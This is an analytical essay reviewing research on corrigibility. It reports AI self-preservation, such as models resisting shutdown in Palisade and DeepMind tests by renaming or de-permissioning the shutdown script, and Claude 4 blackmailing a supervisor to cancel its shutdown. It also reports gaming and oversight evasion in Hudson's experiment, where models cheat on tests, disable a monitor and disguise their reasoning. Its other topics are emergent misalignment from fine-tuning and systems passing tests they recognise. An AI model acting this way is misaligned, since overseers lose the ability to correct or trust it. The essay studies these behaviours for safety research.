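Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 for models fine-tuned to write insecure code, and called it emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the term strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behavior on prompts outside the subject of the training data, the bad content in the responses must also lie outside that subject, and the change must not simply reflect lost competence. If a model is fine-tuned on bad financial advice, giving more bad financial advice doesn't count, but encouraging a user to deceive her doctor probably does.

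The data sets are small compared with pretraining data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one with 3,000 financial questions, each paired with subtly risky advice, such as investing an emergency fund in volatile assets. To measure the effect, the researchers asked the model 56 open-ended questions, collected 1,000 answers to each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment. Answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned.

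*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model's average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared fine-tuning GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice about the same subjects, and only the incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't cause the misalignment. The models responded to the difference between good and bad examples and extended it to subjects the data didn't mention.

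The broad change also seems easier to learn than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fit the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on training prompts in ways that overlapped moderately to strongly with the shifts on unrelated test prompts. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), earlier researchers tried several ways to confine the bad behavior to the training subject, but none fully worked.

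This is encouraging for the wide-margin argument, because if 3,000 pieces of bad advice can shift a model's general conduct, a similar number of corrigible acts might shift it the other way. But Zhang and colleagues found that some questions drew much worse answers than others, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterward. So where a disposition spreads depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the new examples. Developers who fine-tune a robot to admit to breakages, for example, can't assume that it will also admit to overspending.

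### Why quick learning cuts both ways

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides the best evidence that misalignment is easy to repair. The researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on good examples. 200 examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

The 200 examples may have taught the model good behavior, or they may have restored a disposition it had before it was trained on insecure code. The second seems more likely, because GPT-4o behaved well to begin with. In that case, the result is weak evidence about how many examples a model needs to acquire the disposition. The test questions may also have missed any misalignment that remained.

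Even if a model can learn a disposition from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, a similar number can remove it, so easy learning isn't evidence that the disposition will last. Suppose a manufacturer trains its robots to report every breakage, and a hotel chain then fine-tunes them on 3,000 conversations in which staff reassure guests that nothing is wrong. The hotel doesn't intend to make the robots deceptive, and the conversations never mention vases. If the lesson spreads as the financial advice did, the robots may stop reporting breakages anyway.

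Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when only some of the training examples are incorrect. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varied the share of incorrect examples in fine-tuning sets for GPT-4o. Safety and technical performance both dropped sharply when 10% of the examples were incorrect, and the models became extremely unreliable once fewer than half were correct.

This is far less tolerance than the theory of random label noise would suggest, since randomly mislabeling 10% of the examples only raises the number a learner needs by a factor of about 1.6. One reason for the difference is that fine-tuning usually trains a language model to imitate answers, not to choose between two labels. Suppose 10% of the answers to some kind of question are bad, and the model gives a bad answer with probability *q*. Its average training loss is then

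−0.9 ln(1 − *q*) − 0.1 ln *q*

which is lowest when *q* is 0.1. A classifier can follow the majority and be right every time, but the model that best imitates this data gives a bad answer one time in ten. More data only pins the rate more precisely to 10%.

The errors in these sets are also systematic, because they all push in the same direction. Subtle errors, which reviewers are most likely to miss, do more harm than obvious ones. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* found that misalignment rose especially fast with subtle errors, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice.

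The share of bad examples is only a rough guide to how misaligned a model becomes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* estimated how much each training example contributed to the misalignment and found that some bad examples contributed more than others. Most experiments use synthetic advice written to be bad. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that natural data written by people led to broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent during fine-tuning. Ordinary human mistakes may therefore be less dangerous than the results from synthetic data suggest.

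A reviewer can sometimes find nothing wrong with training data that makes a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had the resulting model write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned, even though anyone labeling the sequences by their content would have approved them all.

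None of these studies measured corrigibility itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways, so it scores eight behaviors separately. Repairing one behavior need not repair the others. In the experiment on Llama 3.3, steering the misaligned model toward honesty with a direction from the original model raised its honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above where it started, but between 20.8% and 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. The direction for honesty had survived the fine-tuning that changed the model's behavior, much as the representation of harmfulness survived in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

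### What a model answers and what it does

The easiest way to test a language model for corrigibility is to ask it whether it would accept being shut down. Some alignment researchers warn against reporting the answer as a measurement of corrigibility. A model that answers "yes" has given a corrigible answer, but it might not shut down when an operator interrupts its work. The person reporting the result should let readers judge how well the answer predicts the model's behavior.

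The warning is about whether a test supports the claim people draw from it. It doesn't imply that language models are incorrigible, or that corrigibility is hard to achieve in them. Answers to questions about shutdown could be useful evidence if researchers showed that models which answer "yes" also tend to comply. Without that comparison they are weak evidence, because the question is explicitly about shutdown, while in the task shutdown comes up in a line of output from a software tool, in the middle of other work. The same doubt applies to the multiple-choice questions that Panickssery and colleagues used to find a direction for corrigibility.

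### Tests in which shutdown interrupts a task

Palisade Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, built a test of what models do. Thorstad describes the version that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. Thirteen leading models had to solve a series of math problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems.

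OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. After the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to zero and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when they told the model that this instruction took priority over every other.

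Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates why models resist shutdown. The researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, knowing that this would shut it down.

| What the user told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
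| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

Without a warning, 93% of runs failed, but in many of these the model tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown script rather than sabotage it. With the warning, some of the remaining failures were still only attempts to look around, but in others the model tried to rename the script or remove its permission to run.

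The team also read the model's written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after the warning, it had written about finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these cases, it had also written that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle. When the team moved the shutdown to after the task, so that nothing was left to finish, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their respective runs.

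The Google DeepMind team concluded that the models resisted because their instructions conflicted, and that the test gives little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. The team didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation or claim that its instructions would work elsewhere. Even within this test, 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and 500 runs with about 0.6%. The team also didn't test Grok 4, which resisted most often in Palisade's experiments.

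Readers disagreed about what the result means. One objected that the worrying behavior is the reasoning itself, in which a system notices that staying on would help it reach its goal and acts on that. Explicit instructions can override this reasoning in one case, the objector said, but nobody can list every harmful step that might be useful for some goal. Someone defending the study distinguished between resisting shutdown to finish the current task, which he thought explained all the results, and a general tendency to stay on across tasks. The objector answered that reasoning this way about a single task is concerning enough, because the same reasoning applies to almost any task. Another reader doubted that the original warning was so ambiguous, arguing that someone who hides the pen during a math quiz, after being told to let anyone who comes for it have it, has not honestly misunderstood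 the instruction.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer too much from Palisade's results. The task involved no serious harm, the results come from a single task in a single study, most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one model in thirteen, and better instructions removed resistance in the models Google DeepMind tested. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that such results show resistance in some models and situations, but he doesn't think they establish that future systems would resist when the result would be catastrophic.

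For the argument about margins, the models' motives matter less than the number of borderline cases. In Christiano's shutdown example, the intermediate behaviors were failed attempts to keep control, which were rated low. In the Gemini runs, they included saving work before a shutdown, reading the script first and submitting early. All of these depart from immediate compliance, but a reasonable operator might welcome some of them. Someone classifying the runs has to decide which behaviors still count as corrigible, and that depends on what the operator wanted. The clearer instructions helped partly by specifying this.

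The models' behavior also depended heavily on small changes in the input. A sentence or two from the user raised compliance from 7% to 84% and then to 100%. Models with a firm disposition to keep the operator in control shouldn't have needed to be told how important it was. But once the instructions were clear, the models that Google DeepMind tested did what the operator wanted. That suggests they could recognize corrigible behavior and carry it out, though it doesn't show how many training examples they needed to learn either.

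### Why one failed safety test can't settle the question

Suppose a developer decides not to release a new model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Staying within that scope is part of corrigibility in the broad sense, so the model would have failed to behave corrigibly.

The decision to withhold one model can't test the claim about margins on its own, because a failure in any of the four premises could make a model overstep its limits. The model's input might not have identified the limits. Its training data might have contained too few cases of overstepping, or cases with the wrong labels. Training might have put the boundary in the wrong place, or the model might have represented the limit correctly and acted against it. To separate these explanations, a developer could measure how far apart authorized and unauthorized actions lie in the activations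 of several models, train each model on the same number of examples, and check whether the models with wider margins overstep less often.

### Changing the goal

If a learned boundary is unreliable, developers could instead try to remove the system's reason to resist correction. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to modify almost any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts changes to it.

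Suppose an agent on a grid has to reach a target. Going there directly earns 10 points, but the direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. The agent can first press a button that disables the tile, but the delay reduces its score by 1 point. It can also refuse or accept any shutdown request. The middle column of the table shows what each choice is worth under the original goal.

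| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best by going directly and refusing. If developers forbid refusal, it does best by pressing the button, which is also incorrigible. If they give it a large reward for shutting down, it has a reason to provoke shutdown requests.

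Hudson's transformation replaces the value of each choice with the value it would have if the agent refused all requests, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. In symbols, the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + *δ* if the agent accepts, and *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) if it doesn't

where *Q* is the expected total reward under the original goal and *δ* is the bonus, 0.1 in the table. Accepting a shutdown no longer costs the agent anything, so it has no reason to spend time on the button. The best choice is to go directly and accept. The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, before it carries the action out, and cares about no later reward. A shutdown in the future therefore can't take anything away from it.

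Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal leads to the same performance as the original until somebody requests a change, and that no other corrigible goal performs better as measured by the original goal. This matters because Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

The method requires a network to learn to predict *Q*, but not to sort behavior into corrigible and incorrigible. It also needs a list of the channels through which people may send changes. It assumes that blocking those channels always has some downside for the agent, because the goal doesn't discourage blocking that has none. When Hudson extends the method to agents that build other agents, he assumes that developers know which actions would create an incorrigible one, so they again need a boundary between corrigible and incorrigible.

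Hudson's sense of corrigibility is also narrower than Christiano's. After the transformation, a household robot whose original goal is to get high ratings would still buy a replacement vase to hide an accident, because the cover-up earns a higher rating. The transformation would remove its reason to hide the accident only if it was hiding it to avoid being shut down or having its goal changed. Otherwise, whether the robot keeps people informed depends on its original goal.

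His experiment on language models illustrates the difference. Three models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by cheating. Another model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down before they submitted any code if it detected an intention to cheat. The table gives averages for the three models.

| Instructions | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise its reasoning |
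|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | Not offered | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with the option to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Pursue the transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models almost stopped evading the monitor but cheated as often as before, which is what the theory predicts. Hudson only described the transformed goal in the prompt, so the result depends on how well the models understand and follow a description. He did train agents on the transformed goal in two small grid worlds. In one, they usually accepted the right shutdown requests, while agents trained in other ways almost never behaved as intended. In the other, a large reward for accepting changes worked about as well as the transformed goal. A summary on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference that included *Corrigibility Transformation* in its 2026 program, presents the method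 as the first reliable way to specify such goals without hurting performance. That claim still needs to be tested on language models trained with the transformed goal.

### The basin of attraction

All of these results come from situations that researchers could set up and observe. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it is used in, and a boundary that is right in training may be wrong in use.

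Christiano's 2017 essay gives a reason to think that corrigible systems can survive such shifts. Suppose a system has learned its overseer's preferences only approximately. It still predicts that she would want the approximation improved, so it helps her correct it, and it prefers to build successors that share her preferences instead of its own distorted version. Developers therefore only have to get close enough, and the system will help them with the rest. Christiano calls the range of starting points that are close enough a broad basin of attraction. He compares it to the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side does no lasting harm, rather than a balance beam.

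Unlike a margin, a basin concerns what happens over a series of corrections. It would help even a system that starts with many small errors, as long as each round of correction makes them smaller. Christiano adds that some small changes to a mind would still move it out of the basin. Developers have to design their systems so that the likely errors are the kind that get corrected.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* concedes that testing and repair will remove the flaws people can detect, but denies that this process reaches the flaws that matter most. Its main analogy is a cargo ship that its builders can test on a lake as often as they like, but that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders will quickly fix the leaks that appear on the lake. To make the ship safe at sea, they also need a theory of how the sea differs from the lake, including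 the stresses a storm causes and the effect of salt on bolts.

Developers test AI systems in a laboratory, while the systems are fairly new and have little power. The harder test comes after a system has helped run ten large research projects, improved itself, learned a great deal and thought about its own aims. Developers can't yet say what in their training would keep a system corrigible under these conditions.

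Such a process could mislead its developers. Suppose a system starts with 8 units of detectable error and 2 units that no current test reveals. If each round of repair halves the detectable error, five rounds reduce it by 97%, to 0.25 units. But total error has fallen from 10 units to 2.25, and the developers can't detect 2 of those. The critique also warns that adding examples of bad behavior to the training data may teach a system to pass the tests without removing the cause. If a quarter of the error that seems repaired has only become undetectable, the hidden error grows from 2 units to about 3.9.

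One reply the critique considers is that every repaired problem improves the odds a little, so better tests and tools are still worth having. It accepts this but argues that the gains soon level off as the visible problems run out. Another reply is to extend training slowly into the new conditions, so that developers can catch problems as they appear. The critique argues that a system able to do advanced research may realize it is being tested, and can then easily pass a test of corrigibility. It also argues that reading a system's written reasoning is unlikely to help much, because a system may not have formed a thought about an option until that option is available.

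One reader asked why a system couldn't notice the new problems as it began to meet them, and report them while it still wanted to help. The author accepted that this could happen but thought most such changes would be too quick, because someone who realizes that a habit works against them usually stops endorsing it at once. The reader replied that people often lose their religion in stages, with long periods of doubt. The author granted that this was a decent analogy, in which developers are like a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, and that this sometimes works.

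Another reader pointed out that engineers always move gradually from safe tests to harder ones, for example by taking a ship to sea for half an hour on a calm day. The author replied that extrapolating from safe conditions to unsafe ones requires a theoretical understanding that the field doesn't have. The same reader argued that a capable, nearly aligned system would work out what people want and correct more of its own errors. The author thought the errors a system would correct this way were never the important ones.

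When asked whether the critique assumes that the system has no underlying corrigible motivation, its author called this closer to a conclusion. Many different systems would pass the same tests, just as many boundaries fit the same labels, and only some of those systems would remain corrigible. This is a strong argument against treating good test results as sufficient, but it is weaker support for the author's estimate that the approach is almost certain to fail. That estimate rests on imagining possible flaws and judging how likely each one is, and the author admits that a determined search for flaws can exaggerate the risk.

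The fine-tuning experiments are only indirect evidence in this dispute. Two hundred examples could undo a misaligned disposition, but researchers chose those examples and knew what they were correcting. A test of the basin would start with a slightly flawed model and check whether it helps its developers find and fix flaws they hadn't noticed.

### Whether deference is unnatural

In a long exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than the whole of human values. But he expected that core to be very hard to find through supervised learning from human labels, because he thought deferring to someone else was unnatural for a capable mind.

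Yudkowsky compared building a deferential AI to building a mind that believes 51 is prime, although 51 is 3 × 17. The mind could act on this belief, even at a loss, and still reason well about everything else. But whenever it studied arithmetic or checked its own reasoning, it would find grounds for giving the belief up, so something would have to keep protecting the belief from what the mind learned. Labels that show how to behave as if 51 were prime wouldn't provide that protection. Yudkowsky thought that almost any detailed way of thinking about how to achieve something similarly leads away from deferring to people who want something else, and that this pull gets stronger as a system becomes more capable and begins to revise its own methods.

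He also expected gradient descent to produce functions that match the labels on most inputs but differ from them in odd places. The injury classifier that accepted the exploding eyes fits this description, although it was a small network with no goals.

A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad explains, makes part of this worry precise. It makes six assumptions about an agent's preferences, one of which is that the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. An agent that meets all six will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog prefers to eat it, but that preference needn't hold once its owner has asked it to stop. An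 agent could likewise prefer to continue its work unless somebody asks it to shut down. The example shows that capable animals can defer, but Yudkowsky's claim is about minds that revise their own way of thinking, which a dog doesn't do.

Christiano answered by separating three questions: whether people can combine several agents into a stronger one without introducing incorrigible aims, how much larger a model has to be if it must behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job, and how likely a model trained to be corrigible in one situation is to remain corrigible in a new one. He thought Yudkowsky was mostly objecting to the claim that corrigibility is likely to carry over to new situations, and his own agenda doesn't depend on that claim. He later softened a remark that he didn't care about the third question, saying that it is worth studying and that other approaches do rely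 on corrigibility carrying over.

This reply limits what the margin argument can take from Christiano. When he asks how easy corrigibility is to learn, he means how much extra capacity a model needs, not how few labels will make it behave well everywhere. Someone who hopes that a robot trained on a few labeled vases can be trusted with a power station is relying on the kind of generalization he set aside.

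Christiano hopes to make models behave well on new inputs by searching for failures during training, proving properties of the model and looking inside it. A participant in the exchange suspected that the basin contains mainly systems that seem corrigible until they have a chance to rebel. Such a system might spend 99% of its thinking on good behavior and 1% on working out whether it is still in training. Christiano replied that a system waiting for its chance is already outside the basin. He thinks the basin is useful because a system can leave it only through a distinct event, not by slowly getting worse, so developers have something definite to look for.

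By Christiano's standard, if an input would cause a failure, the search during training must be much more likely to find it than ordinary use is. He suggested giving the searchers an advantage, such as access to the model's activations or permission to describe a situation without producing it in full. Redwood's contractors had a much smaller advantage, and they could still find failures after adversarial training.
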